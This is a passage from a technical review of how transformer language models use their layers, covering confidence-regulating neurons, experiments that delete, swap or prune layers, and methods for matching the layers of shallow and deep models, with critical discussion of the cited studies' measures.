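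Entropy neurons only partly explain a model's confidence. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions changes its confidence, but *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that largely the same entropy neurons are present before and after, with very similar weights. Adjusting confidence may also take more than one layer. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) studied several open models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and found that confidence kept changing in the upper layers after the models had settled on an answer. They also found a direction in the residual stream along which shifting the state improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

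These experiments are better evidence about the last layers than counts of suppression neurons, because most of them change something in the model and measure the result. They show that late components regulate confidence, but not that late layers remove outdated features from the residual stream, which is the other half of the sharpening hypothesis.

Gerstner and Schütze looked for such removal in 12 models with gated neurons, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They compared the direction each neuron reads from the stream with the direction it writes. In the early and middle layers of all 12 models, the two directions tended to be similar, so the neurons strengthened or extended what they detected. In the last layers, the directions tended to be opposed, as we would expect if the neurons removed what they detected. Gerstner and Schütze connect this with residual sharpening, but they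 analyzed only the weights and left testing the effect of ablating these neurons to later work.

A neuron's weights can also be misleading about what it does. Judging by its weights, one neuron in the last layer of OLMo 7B should make "again" less likely. But after words such as "once", where "again" is plausible, it made "again" slightly more likely. In GPT-2, neurons whose output opposes the input they respond to appear mostly in the early layers, so small GPT-2 models may be poor guides to how newer models finish a prediction.

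### Does the sharpening stage grow with depth?

If prediction neurons peak at 85% of depth in every model, the number of layers after the peak grows in proportion to the model's depth, from about two in the 12-layer GPT-2 to about seven in the 48-layer version. But Lad and colleagues give only one approximate figure for all 11 models, and a stage with a fixed number of layers would produce nearly the same figure. The table compares the two possibilities, using four layers as an example of a fixed length.

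| Layers in the model | Layers after the peak, if it is always at 85% | Position of the peak, if four layers always follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.8 | 0.67 |
| 24 | 3.6 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 4.8 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 5.4 | 0.89 |
| 48 | 7.2 | 0.92 |

The peak could always be at about 85% of the model's depth, or it could always be followed by four layers. These possibilities differ by less than one layer in eight of the 11 models, which have 24 or 32 layers. If exactly four layers followed the peak in every model, its average position would be at 84% of depth. The two possibilities differ clearly only in the shallowest and deepest GPT-2 models. In the 12-layer model, the peak would be near layer 10 under the first and layer 8 under the second. In the 48-layer model, it would be near layer 41 or layer 44.

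Other measurements suggest that this stage is short, though none tests its length directly. In Llama 3.1 70B, a stage spanning 15% of the layers would cover 12, but the late increase in relative update size covers only the last few. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, neurons that strongly oppose their own input form a separate group in the last three.

There is also a reason to expect entropy neurons in the last layer of any model. Because every layer normalizes its input, a neuron that lengthened the residual stream halfway up would weaken the input to every later layer as well as the final scores, while one in the last layer affects only the scores. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in the last layer of both the 12-layer GPT-2 and the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, but they examined no other layers, so deeper models could have them in more layers. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron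 with the opposite effect in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 Medium, so even in a 24-layer model this kind of control isn't limited to a single layer.

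## Deleting and swapping layers in models of different depth

To test directly whether a model needs a layer, researchers can remove it or reorder the model's layers and see how much the output changes. If every layer depended closely on the one below, either change should ruin the output. Lad and colleagues tried both on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models.

### The two interventions

Suppose that layer 3 adds f(h) to whatever state h it receives, and layer 4 adds g(h). The state after both layers is then one of the following:

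    intact:           h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))
    layers swapped:   h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))
    layer 3 deleted:  h + g(h)

Suppose the residual stream h entering layer 3 is the single number 10, layer 3 always adds 1, and layer 4 adds 10% of its input. The intact model gives 12.1, swapping the two layers gives 12.0, and deleting layer 3 gives 11.0. The swap changes the output less because both layers still add their updates to the stream, and only the part of each update that depends on the other layer changes.

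Lad and colleagues ran each altered model, without retraining it, on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They compared its output with the intact model's by measuring the KL divergence, the share of positions at which the top token stayed the same, and the change in entropy.

Lad and colleagues report that models with a layer deleted or two neighboring layers swapped kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions. The output probabilities became spread across many tokens, rather than concentrating on the same token for every input. In the middle of the stack, swapping two neighboring layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the layers' operations can run in either order, but say that this idea needs more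 testing.

The results for the last layer are mixed. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers did about as much harm as removing the first layer, while GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions after the swap. Yet the same paper describes removing or moving the final layer as breaking the model, with no exception for GPT-2. The case for a separate sharpening stage rests partly on sensitivity at the end of the stack, so the case is weaker if GPT-2 lacks it.

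### Ensembles and self-repair

Why does a missing layer do so little damage? Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections make a network behave like an ensemble, an idea that Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie proposed for image networks in 2016. If we treat the layers as linear for simplicity, the state after two layers expands into four terms:

    h + f(h) + g(h) + g(f(h))

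Each term is a path through the network that uses neither layer, one of them, or both. A 12-layer stack has 2¹², or 4,096, paths. Deleting one layer removes half the paths in a model of any depth, but most of the short ones survive. Of the paths that pass through exactly k of L layers, a fraction k/L use any given layer, so the deletion removes 25% of the three-layer paths in a 12-layer model but about 6% in a 48-layer model. If short paths contribute most of the model's output, losing one layer should hurt a deeper model less.

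Real layers aren't linear, so the paths aren't truly separate. Deleting a layer may also change what other layers do. Lad and colleagues cite work on self-repair, in which later components change their output to make up for a missing one. Suppose a layer normally raises the score of "Paris" by 2, and later layers raise it by an extra 1.5 when that layer is absent. Deleting the layer then lowers the score by only 0.5, which makes the layer look a quarter as important as it is.

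If layers act as an ensemble, removing one leaves the others' updates unchanged, whereas self-repair requires the remaining layers to change their updates to compensate. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B hardly changed the later layers' updates, so those layers can't have been compensating much. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' updates a lot, which could be repair or damage.

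### Are deeper models more robust?

Lad and colleagues claimed in the abstract of their paper's first version that models with more layers are more robust. They left this claim out of the revised abstract, and there are good reasons to doubt that their experiments support it.

One layer is 8.3% of a 12-layer GPT-2 and 2.1% of the 48-layer version, so deleting one layer would hurt the deeper model less even if both models were equally redundant throughout. Swapping two adjacent layers would also hurt the deeper model less, because it moves each layer by a forty-eighth of the stack instead of a twelfth. A fair test compares equal fractions, for example one layer out of 12 with four out of 48.

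The experimenter also has to remove all four layers together, because multiplying the damage from one deletion by four can underestimate the total. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed layers from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Removing layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, removing layers 5 and 15 raised it by 11.8%, and removing layers 5, 13 and 15 raised it by 22.3%. If the effects of separate deletions added up, the increases for two and three layers would be only 10.5% and 17.0%.

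Comparing GPT-2 with Pythia doesn't isolate depth either. Lad and colleagues found GPT-2 more robust and suggest two causes besides its number of layers. Training with dropout probably made it more redundant. Its layers also have fewer parameters (about 31 million each in the 48-layer model, compared with about 50 million in Pythia 1.4B), so deleting one removes less of the model's computation. The researchers say they can't determine whether dropout, the arrangement of attention and MLP, the number of layers, or some combination explains the difference.

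GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M both have 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so their layers are about the same size. Garcia tested how much each model's output changes when one layer's weights overwrite another's. The least harmful replacement gave a KL divergence of 0.036 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.137 in Pythia 410M. GPT-2's advantage on this test therefore doesn't depend on having more or smaller layers, although dropout, training data and several design differences could still explain it.

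*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test of whether models of different depth respond similarly to losing the same fraction of their layers. The study skipped equal shares of the middle layers in Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. Benchmark performance declined in a similar way in all three, which suggests that the 80-layer model can lose more layers than the 32-layer one mainly because it has more of them. Width also grows across these models, so greater depth could make them more tolerant of skipped layers while greater width makes them less tolerant, but the results don't require that explanation.

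Sun and colleagues also found large differences between models of equal depth. Among three models with 32 layers, Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in the order of its layers.

### Removing up to half the layers

Engineers have a practical interest in deletion, because a model with fewer layers is cheaper to run. Removing layers for this purpose is a form of pruning. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, pruned seven models with 32 to 80 layers. To remove n layers, they looked for the block of n consecutive layers that changed the direction of the state least, measured as

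    distance = arccos(cosine of the block's input and output) / π

A cosine of 0.95, for example, gives a distance of 0.10. They averaged the distances over many texts, using the state at the last token of each, and removed the block with the smallest average. They then trained the shortened model briefly on ordinary web text, a step they call healing.

Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The point at which accuracy collapsed differed between model families.

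| Models | Layers | Share removed at collapse | Layers removed at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | 45–55% | 14–18, 18–22 and 36–44 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 35% | 11 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% | 8 |

The first generation of Qwen models collapsed when about 20% of their layers were deleted. A model's family matters more here than its number of layers. Three models with 32 layers collapsed at points ranging from 25% to around 50%, while the three Llama 2 models, which differ greatly in depth, collapsed within about ten percentage points of each other.

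The Llama 2 figures are also evidence that the number of layers a model needs is not fixed. The 32-layer model could answer questions with about 16 layers. If 16 were enough in general, the 80-layer model should have survived losing 64 layers, or 80%, but it collapsed after losing about half. Gromov and colleagues report, however, that larger and deeper models tolerated losing a somewhat larger fraction of their layers. They suggest that small models may have less redundancy because they train on more data relative to their size, or that deep models can lose more layers before they fail.

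Part of this robustness comes from the choice of test. If a model gives the four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and pruning changes them to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the model still chooses the first option, so its accuracy is unaffected, although the KL divergence from the original prediction is 0.27 bits. The loss on ordinary text is more sensitive. In the healed models, it rose slowly and steadily from the start of pruning, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Without healing, it jumped to the level of random guessing at roughly the same fraction of layers removed as MMLU accuracy did.

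The layers that Gromov and colleagues could remove were mostly deep ones, but not the last. Cutting the deepest layers other than the final one worked nearly as well as choosing the block by distance, if the model was then healed with extra training. Without healing, this simpler method failed quickly. Healing can repair the mismatch where the stack has been cut, so healed models are weaker evidence of what the original layers did than frozen ones. Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuning shortened versions of Llama 2 7B on a set of science questions helped when they had skipped less than 30% of the layers but did harm when they had skipped more.

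*ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores layers individually, using a Block Influence score based on the similarity between a layer's input and output, and removes those that change the state least. The paper reports better results than earlier pruning methods and signs of similar redundancy in models that aren't transformers.

A layer that changes the state only slightly can still be important to the model. Garcia used Block Influence to choose three layers to remove from Llama 3.1 8B, which selected layers 2, 3 and 5, counting from zero. Removing them raised perplexity by 489.5%, compared with 40.4% for three randomly chosen layers. Much of the later computation apparently depends on small changes made by some early layers. This fits Yoo's finding that the largest part of an update need not be the important part.

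Which layers look redundant may also depend on the calibration objective, the quantity used to judge the pruned model. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on computer-vision models, cites recent experiments on Llama and Qwen in which changing this objective substantially changed the pattern of redundancy. If that result holds up, a map of redundant layers from one model is a poor guide to another unless the objective is the same.

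### Order matters more for mathematics

When Sun and colleagues replaced all the middle layers of Llama 2 7B with copies of the center layer, performance fell more than with any other change they tried, and much more than when they skipped the same layers. The repeated updates pushed the hidden state away from anything the later layers were trained to process. This suggests that the middle layers are not interchangeable copies of one operation.

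Changing the order of the middle layers did less damage than skipping them. Running them in random order worked better than running them in reverse, perhaps because random shuffling leaves some pairs of layers in their original order. Both worked better than giving all the middle layers the same input and averaging their outputs, though that still worked better than skipping them. The layers therefore do different things, and most can still contribute when they receive unfamiliar input.

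Mathematics is the exception, as performance fell much faster on GSM8K's word problems than on tests of common sense. On a problem asking for the total cost of several sets of clothes, the model with a few middle layers running side by side set up the right calculations but worked out 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 rather than 49.50. Gromov and colleagues also found that removing any layers from Llama 2 70B lowered its GSM8K score.

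These results don't clearly show that later layers reason while earlier ones store knowledge, though Gromov and colleagues propose something close to this. Their second example of a reasoning test is HellaSwag, the passage-continuation test, where scores also fell with any amount of pruning. Sun and colleagues put HellaSwag among the tests that depend less on reasoning, because its scores fell relatively little after their changes. The two groups altered different layers and only one retrained its models, so the results aren't contradictory, but "reasoning" is too vague a term to explain both. Sun and colleagues also cite earlier pruning work in which the shortened models remained worse at factual questions even after retraining, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that deeper layers store little knowledge.

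The agreement on GSM8K is more convincing. It also suggests that the usual robustness figures, which come from ordinary text and multiple-choice tests, exaggerate how freely one can rearrange a model's layers.

### Effects on the current token and on later ones

A layer's output at one position can affect both the prediction there and the processing at later positions. Csordás and colleagues separated these effects in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped a layer at a chosen position in the text and at every earlier position, then measured changes only at the positions after it.

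Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers near the top. Such a skip still changes the prediction at the current position, so the late layers do contribute, but most of what they compute is used only to predict the next token.

Some decline of this kind is inevitable, because a layer's update can reach later positions only through the attention in the layers above it. In an 80-layer model, layer 10 can affect later positions through 70 more layers, and layer 70 through only ten. The last layer can't affect them at all while the text is fixed. This constraint would explain a gradual decline with depth, but not why nearly the whole second half has so little influence. Hu and colleagues extended the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that models of every size make limited use of their later layers,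 although they caution that some of their measures are unstable.

The experiment uses existing text, so it misses one way that late layers affect later tokens. When a model writes its own answer, a wrong token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. This may help explain why damage to late layers is so harmful on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a calculation. But long answers can't be the whole explanation, because Gromov and colleagues found that models were about as robust on a version of MMLU where they write out their reasoning first as on the ordinary version.

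### Replacing a layer and exchanging two layers

Garcia, an independent researcher, shows that whether two layers count as equivalent can depend on the test. In a replacement, layer 5's weights, for example, overwrite layer 4's, so layer 5's computation runs twice and layer 4's doesn't run. An exchange swaps the two layers' weights, so both computations still run. For each change, Garcia measured the KL divergence from the intact model in nats. For replacement, he tried both directions and kept the larger value.

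Of the 276 possible pairs of layers in GPT-2 Medium, 18 had a replacement divergence below 0.05 and 98, just over a third, were below 0.10. Most of the pairs with the lowest divergence were between layers 4 and 8. Every pair of neighboring layers was below 0.10 except the first, which had a divergence of 2.60. This conflicts with the paper's claim that every pair including the last layer was above 2.0, since the last two layers are neighbors. Exchanging layers gave similar results in this model.

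Even close pairs don't have similar weights. Merging layers 4 and 5, the closest pair, by averaging their weights raised perplexity by 677%. The two layers have similar effects on the output but produce them in different ways.

The two tests disagree more in some newer models. Garcia ranked the layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B by each test and removed three layers according to each ranking.

| Measurement | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
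|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 36 | 32 |
| Lowest divergence, replacement | 0.171 | 0.005 |
| Lowest divergence, exchange | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| Rise in perplexity, layers chosen by replacement | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| Rise in perplexity, layers chosen by exchange | 10.2% | 40.3% |

In Qwen3-8B, no pair passed the 0.10 threshold under replacement, but 18 of the 102 pairs tested passed it under exchange. The exchange ranking was also much better than the replacement ranking for choosing which layers to remove. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of 31 neighboring pairs had a replacement divergence below 0.05, and the two rankings worked equally well. The text samples and sets of pairs differed between the models, so small differences in divergence mean little.

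The last two rows are surprising because Llama lost more than Qwen when layers were removed according to the exchange ranking, even though Llama's layers were easier to replace and exchange and a similar share of each stack was removed. The invented example of layers 3 and 4 shows how this can happen. Swapping them barely mattered because neither depended much on the other, but deleting layer 3 lost its whole contribution. A low exchange divergence means only that the order of two layers matters little, and the model may still need both.

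The gap between the tests develops mainly during training. Garcia tracked it across neighboring layers in two 24-layer Pythia models. From random initialization to the end of training, the average replacement divergence minus the average exchange divergence grew from 0.035 to 0.263 in the 410M model and from 0.034 to 0.403 in the 1.4B model, though not steadily. At the end, the larger model had the higher average gap but the lower median (0.067, against 0.148 in the smaller model). Most of its layer pairs had become closer on this measure, while a few had become much more specialized. Extra layers can't explain the difference between the models, since both have the same depth.

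Garcia also trained small models with 6, 12 and 24 layers from scratch. Their parameter counts, from 45 to 101 million, are consistent with adding layers at a fixed width, which would make this a rare test of depth alone. The average ratio of exchange divergence to replacement divergence fell from 1.37 to 1.01 to 0.60, so in these models added depth made changing the order of layers less harmful relative to losing one. The models are tiny and their training was short, but the trend is what we would expect if deeper models divided their work into steps that are individually useful and depend less on their exact order.

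Published models are less regular. The lowest replacement divergence in GPT-2 falls from 0.099 with 12 layers to 0.036 with 24 and 0.017 with 36, then rises slightly to 0.020 with 48. A deeper model has more pairs of neighboring layers, so its lowest divergence would tend to be smaller even if nothing else changed. The number of pairs below 0.05 doesn't keep growing with depth either, and falls from 26 of 35 in the 36-layer model to 10 of 47 in the 48-layer model, which has an unusually specialized layer about a quarter of the way up.

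### Robustness as evidence about function

When a model still works after losing a layer, the layers above must be able to use a state that the missing layer hasn't changed. This is good evidence that the states in the middle of the stack share a common format. It is weaker evidence about what the missing layer did, because the usual measures average over many tokens. A layer that was essential for 2% of tokens and irrelevant to the rest could be removed while 98% of the top predictions stayed the same. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing layers 4 and 5 gave an average divergence of 0.036 but a maximum of 0.25. Removing one layer from Qwen3-8B left it with about 96% of its original accuracy on HellaSwag, but only 75% on LAMBADA, where the model must produce the exact last word of a passage.

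Conversely, severe damage after a deletion can make a layer seem to do more with a particular text than it does. Like the logit lens, deletion removes the average of an update as well as the part specific to the text. The model could then fail because its later layers receive states unlike any in training, even if the deleted layer had done little with that text. Setting the update to its average value instead of zero would help to separate the two causes. Lad and colleagues chose zero to make their deletions comparable with their swaps, so the failure at the first layer combines both kinds of damage.

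Deleting layers is also a poor way to locate most stage boundaries. It does a lot of damage at the start of the stack, sometimes a lot at the end, and little throughout the middle. Feature engineering and prediction ensembling both happen in the middle, so the size of the damage doesn't show where the boundary between them is or how it moves as models get deeper. To find out whether the middle layers of a deep model do the same work as those of a shallow one, we need to compare their states directly.

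## Matching the layers of shallow and deep models

Two separately trained models store information in different coordinates, so comparing their states number by number is meaningless. One model might represent "this word is plural" mostly in the twelfth number of its state, while another spreads it over several hundred numbers. Deeper models are usually wider too, so the two states often have different lengths. Some researchers train a map that translates one model's states into the other's coordinates. Others check whether relationships within one model, such as which sentences have similar states, also hold in the other.

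### A linear map for every pair of layers

Csordás and colleagues used maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. The two models share a tokenizer, so their states line up token by token. The researchers also wanted models that had learned independently, since a small model trained to imitate a larger one might resemble it for that reason alone. They trained a separate linear map f for every combination of a layer in the small model and a layer in the large one, and scored it by its relative error:

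    relative error = ‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

The error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for predicting a vector of zeros. One model has 28 layers and the other has 48, so one map for each pair of layers makes 1,344 maps. Training them took 80 GPU-days. The researchers list using only one pair of models as a limitation.

When Csordás and colleagues plotted the errors as a grid, the lowest ones ran along the diagonal. Each layer of the large model was easiest to predict from the small-model layer at about the same relative depth, though some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. They conclude that the large model is more likely to be a "stretched out" version of the small one, computing its output in smaller steps, than to do something entirely new.

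The diagonal is evidence against the new layers all being added at the end or all at the start, because 20 layers of the large model would then have no counterparts in the small one. It is harder to rule out from a grid of errors that only the middle grows while the ends stay fixed, because the matches would then lie within about three layers of the diagonal.

### Other explanations for the diagonal

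Both models start by embedding the same token and end by predicting the same next token, and each layer in between changes the residual stream only slightly. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the states of neighboring layers often had a cosine similarity close to 1. Any two models that move gradually from the same start to the same end will match early layers with early ones and late layers with late ones, whatever the layers compute. This explains a band from corner to corner but not a straight one, so the informative part of the result is how closely the matches follow equal relative depth.

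The similarity between neighboring layers also weakens the test for new computation, which depends on how many of the large model's layers are predictable. If a map can predict the state after layer 30, a similar map can usually predict the state after layer 31, which is nearly the same vector. All 48 layers could be predictable even if 20 of them added something new.

The extra layers' contribution could be in the part of the deep model's state that the map fails to predict. Suppose the best map has a relative error of 0.30, which leaves 9% of the state's squared length unexplained. If the next layer adds an update one-fifth as long as the state, in a direction that can't be predicted from the small model, the error rises only to about 0.35, which would appear on a heat map as a slightly different shade.

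Low errors can also be misleading. Csordás and colleagues attribute the high cosines to anisotropy, the tendency of a model's states to point in similar directions. If all states share a component of length 10, and the part that varies with the text has length 3, a map that always returns the shared component has a relative error of 0.29, even though it uses no information about the text.

Even a map that does use the text may miss how a model combines words. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) fitted linear maps between models on ordinary sentences, then gave one model the original sentence and the other an altered one, such as "The doctor advised the president" instead of "The president advised the doctor". The maps worked almost as well, although changes to negation reduced the match sharply. This may be partly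 because they averaged each sentence's states over all its tokens, which hides some effects of word order. If a deeper model were better at working out who did what to whom, a measure like this could easily miss it.

A better test would predict each layer's update instead of the whole state. An update excludes what earlier layers added, so neighboring layers would no longer resemble each other automatically. If the large model only takes smaller steps, an update in the small model should predict the combined update of the one or two layers at the same relative depth in the large model.

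The errors also need a baseline from models of equal depth. Comparing the five copies of GPT-2 Medium that Gurnee and colleagues studied, which differ only in their random starting weights, would show how much error remains when neither model has extra layers. Comparing Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, which have 28 layers each, would show roughly how much error a difference in width adds. If the errors in these pairs were as large as those between the 28-layer and 48-layer models, the remaining error would not be evidence that depth adds anything.

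Researchers could also replace a state in the large model with the map's prediction and run the remaining layers. If the large model then failed mainly on questions that the small model also gets wrong, the part of the state that the map missed would account for much of the large model's advantage.

### Maps that mix several layers

Csordás and colleagues matched one layer with one layer. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let each layer of the target model draw on several layers of the source model. They trained maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For target layer i, the method first mixes the states s of all L source layers:

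    mixed state = a_i1 × s_1 + a_i2 × s_2 + ... + a_iL × s_L

The weights a are positive and add up to 1. A small network, the same for every layer, then maps the mixed state into the target model's coordinates. The weights and the network are trained together to minimize the squared prediction error, so the weights show which source layers are used to predict each target layer.

Much of the weight lay near the line of equal relative depth, in a band several layers wide. When the two models had different depths, the band often curved away from that line around the middle of the network. This bend is more consistent with some change in the middle layers that happens at different relative depths in the two models than with four fixed layers at each end, which would leave the midpoint where it was and so wouldn't produce the bend.

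However, a wide band of weights doesn't establish that the work of one layer in the target is spread over several in the source. If layers 13, 14 and 15 have nearly the same state, training can divide the weight among them in many ways without affecting the error. Mixing source layers may also compensate for using one network to translate every layer, whereas Csordás and colleagues' method had a separate translation for each.

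Sudakov and colleagues report that predictions got worse when they limited a trained map to the single source layer with the most weight. This is partly expected because the rest of the map had adapted to the full mixture. Their comparison with fixed pairings is fairer because they trained the translating network separately for each pairing. The table gives the results for maps from larger to smaller models, using the final token of 300 test prompts.

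| Measure | Matched from the output | Matched by relative depth | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state is the nearest to the predicted one | 0.759 | 0.757 | 0.847 |
| Predicted state is the nearest to the true one | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.958 |
| Overlap of the five nearest prompts | 0.381 | 0.395 | 0.433 |
| Overlap of the five likeliest next tokens | 0.407 | 0.411 | 0.422 |

Matching layers by relative depth did better than matching them from the output on three of the four measures, but mostly by very little. The two columns may not cover the same model pairs, since matching from the output works only if the source has at least as many layers as the target. The learned weights were clearly better, especially between models from different families. They also did better when they could vary with the prompt, which suggests that no single table of matching layers fits every text.

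### Matching from the output end

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, reached the opposite conclusion about fixed pairings. They combined two models' key-value caches, the stored vectors through which attention reads earlier tokens, so that one model could pass its understanding of a text to the other without writing it out. Each layer of the receiving model needs a partner in the other model. They tried pairing layers by relative depth, and pairing them from the output back, starting with the two last layers, then the two second-to-last. They write that pairing from the output "empirically performs slightly better", but give no figures for the difference.

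The two pairings agree near the output and differ more toward the input, so choosing between them would make little difference if most of the useful information came from late layers.

Fu and colleagues also judged the pairings by the accuracy of the receiving model's answers, not by whether the paired layers did similar processing. A trained network combined each pair of caches, and a switch for each layer could turn the transfer off where it didn't help, so a poor match in the early layers might not lower accuracy. Keys and values also contain only what attention reads from the stream, so the best pairing for caches may not be the best for whole states.

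### Decoding one model's states with another's output

A third result seems to show that the middle layers do not correspond at all. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) trained linear maps between Qwen 2.5 7B (28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers) on about 1.55 million pairs of tokens from 4,000 MMLU questions. They then passed the translated states to the second model's unembedding matrix and had the combined system answer 100 new questions.

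Translating Qwen's final state into Llama's coordinates gave 70% accuracy, the same as Qwen on its own. Translating Llama's into Qwen's gave 58%, the same as Llama on its own. (Another table in the same paper gives 68% and 48% for what appears to be the same test.) One layer earlier, accuracy was 67% from Qwen to Llama and zero from Llama to Qwen. A quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up, it was zero in both directions. Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility between models is a property of their output spaces and not evidence of shared reasoning.

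The failures in the middle are weak support for this, because the experiment decodes the translated state directly with the unembedding matrix. The halfway map translates Qwen's state after layer 14 into Llama's state after layer 16. Even a perfect translation would only reproduce Llama's own state at that depth, and the logit lens shows that the unembedding matrix often can't decode such a state. The zeros would therefore be unsurprising even if the two models were identical. The result at three-quarters is somewhat more informative, since predictions in many models start to become readable by then. Running Llama's remaining 16 layers on the halfway translation would be a proper test of the middle layers.

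Gorbett and Jana also write that the maps fit the training pairs to machine precision, with an error of about 10⁻¹². A linear map with about 4,000 inputs can't normally fit 1.55 million pairs that closely. The figure more likely measures how accurately the software solved the equations, not how well one model's middle layers predict the other's.

### Similarity and model size

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared 23 language models with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. The hypothesis in the title is that models develop increasingly similar representations as they grow. Murphy and Brostow mainly studied how a small change to a state would affect the output. For each word and layer, they calculated the direction that raises the word's score the most:

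    v = Jᵀ u

Here u is the word's vector in the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the final normalization, and J describes how a small change at that layer affects the final state, averaged over many texts. Within each model, they calculated the cosine between these directions for every pair of 1,456 common words. They then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the resulting tables. CKA is 1 if two tables are proportional and averages 0 if they are unrelated. It needs no map between the models' vector spaces, because rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves their cosines unchanged.

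For models from different families, CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of depth. Much of this late similarity comes from the unembedding matrix, which gives a CKA of 0.64 on its own. When the researchers kept that matrix but reset all the layers to random weights, CKA was still 0.57, because residual connections carry information past untrained layers too. Training the layers therefore raises CKA by about 0.21 over this control. Csordás and colleagues' maps would benefit from a similar control.

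Murphy and Brostow also offer evidence that the middle layers of different models correspond. They fitted a rotation between two models' directions for 6,000 words and applied it to the directions for 300 others. Adding a rotated direction to the receiving model's states changed the scores of other words in much the same pattern as adding that model's own direction for the same word. The rank correlation was 0.78 about halfway through the model and 0.72 in the late layers. This tests the middle layers better than Gorbett and Jana's method because the remaining layers still run after the intervention. But the models in each pair were of similar size, and Murphy and Brostow matched them only at equal relative depth.

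Late-layer similarity also increased with size within each family, by about 0.05 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Most of the increase occurred below about a billion parameters, and similarity leveled off above that. Both Qwen models in Csordás and colleagues' experiment are larger than this, so the trend gives little reason to expect that adding layers to the smaller one would make its late layers more like those of other models. Parameter count depends on both depth and width, so either could explain the increase among small models.

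Even that rise may depend on the measure. Wu and Khosla cite work by Gröger and colleagues (2026), who corrected similarity scores for the effects of width and of choosing which layers to compare. After the correction, overall similarity mostly stopped increasing with scale, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbors still increased. Choosing layers matters because two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs of layers, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. The best match will therefore tend to score higher for the deeper models even if they are no more alike. Murphy and Brostow avoided this problem by fixing in advance which relative depths to compare.

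### How measures and tokenizers affect the match

These studies disagree partly because they count different things as a match, and partly because they handle tokenizers differently.

| Source | What it compares | What counts as a match | Handling of tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | States | Low relative error | Both models use the same one |
| Sudakov and colleagues | States | Mainly, the same prompt is the nearest neighbor | Uses only the last token of each prompt |
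| Fu and colleagues | Keys and values | More accurate answers | Splits each token again with the other tokenizer |
| Gorbett and Jana | States | Correct answers from the other model's output | Pairs tokens by where they end in the text |
| Murphy and Brostow | Directions that raise word scores | Similar cosines between words | Uses words that are one token in every model |

Wu and Khosla show that the similarity between two models can depend heavily on how it is measured. Across 16 models, they correlated the distances between sentences in one model's second-to-last layer with the distances in another's. The average correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 over pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 0.5%. Two models may both place recipes far from football reports, for example, but differ in which recipes they place closest together. Layers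 will therefore match more easily under a measure dominated by broad differences than under one that requires the exact prompt or the exact next token.

Different tokenizers add mismatches unrelated to depth. Suppose one model's tokenizer keeps "unbelievable" as a single token and the other's splits it into "un", "believ" and "able". Gorbett and Jana's method pairs all three pieces with the first model's state after the whole word. At "un", the second model hasn't processed the rest of the word and has to predict "believ", while the first is predicting the next word. The two states should differ, even if the models work in the same way.

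Among 23 pairs of larger models, the share of tokens that matched exactly correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the generated text. But the pairs fall into two groups, with at least 67% of tokens in common in the good pairs and at most 24% in the failures, so the correlation may largely reflect a difference between families. Gemma models did poorly with other families in this test, and Sudakov and colleagues also found Gemma's layer matches less clear. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison, Gemma 3 again had lower similarity than the rest, at 0.66 to 0.71, even though every word they compared is a single token in all five families, so differences in how models split words are unlikely to be the whole reason that Gemma's layers are harder to match.

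## Where the boundaries between stages fall as models grow

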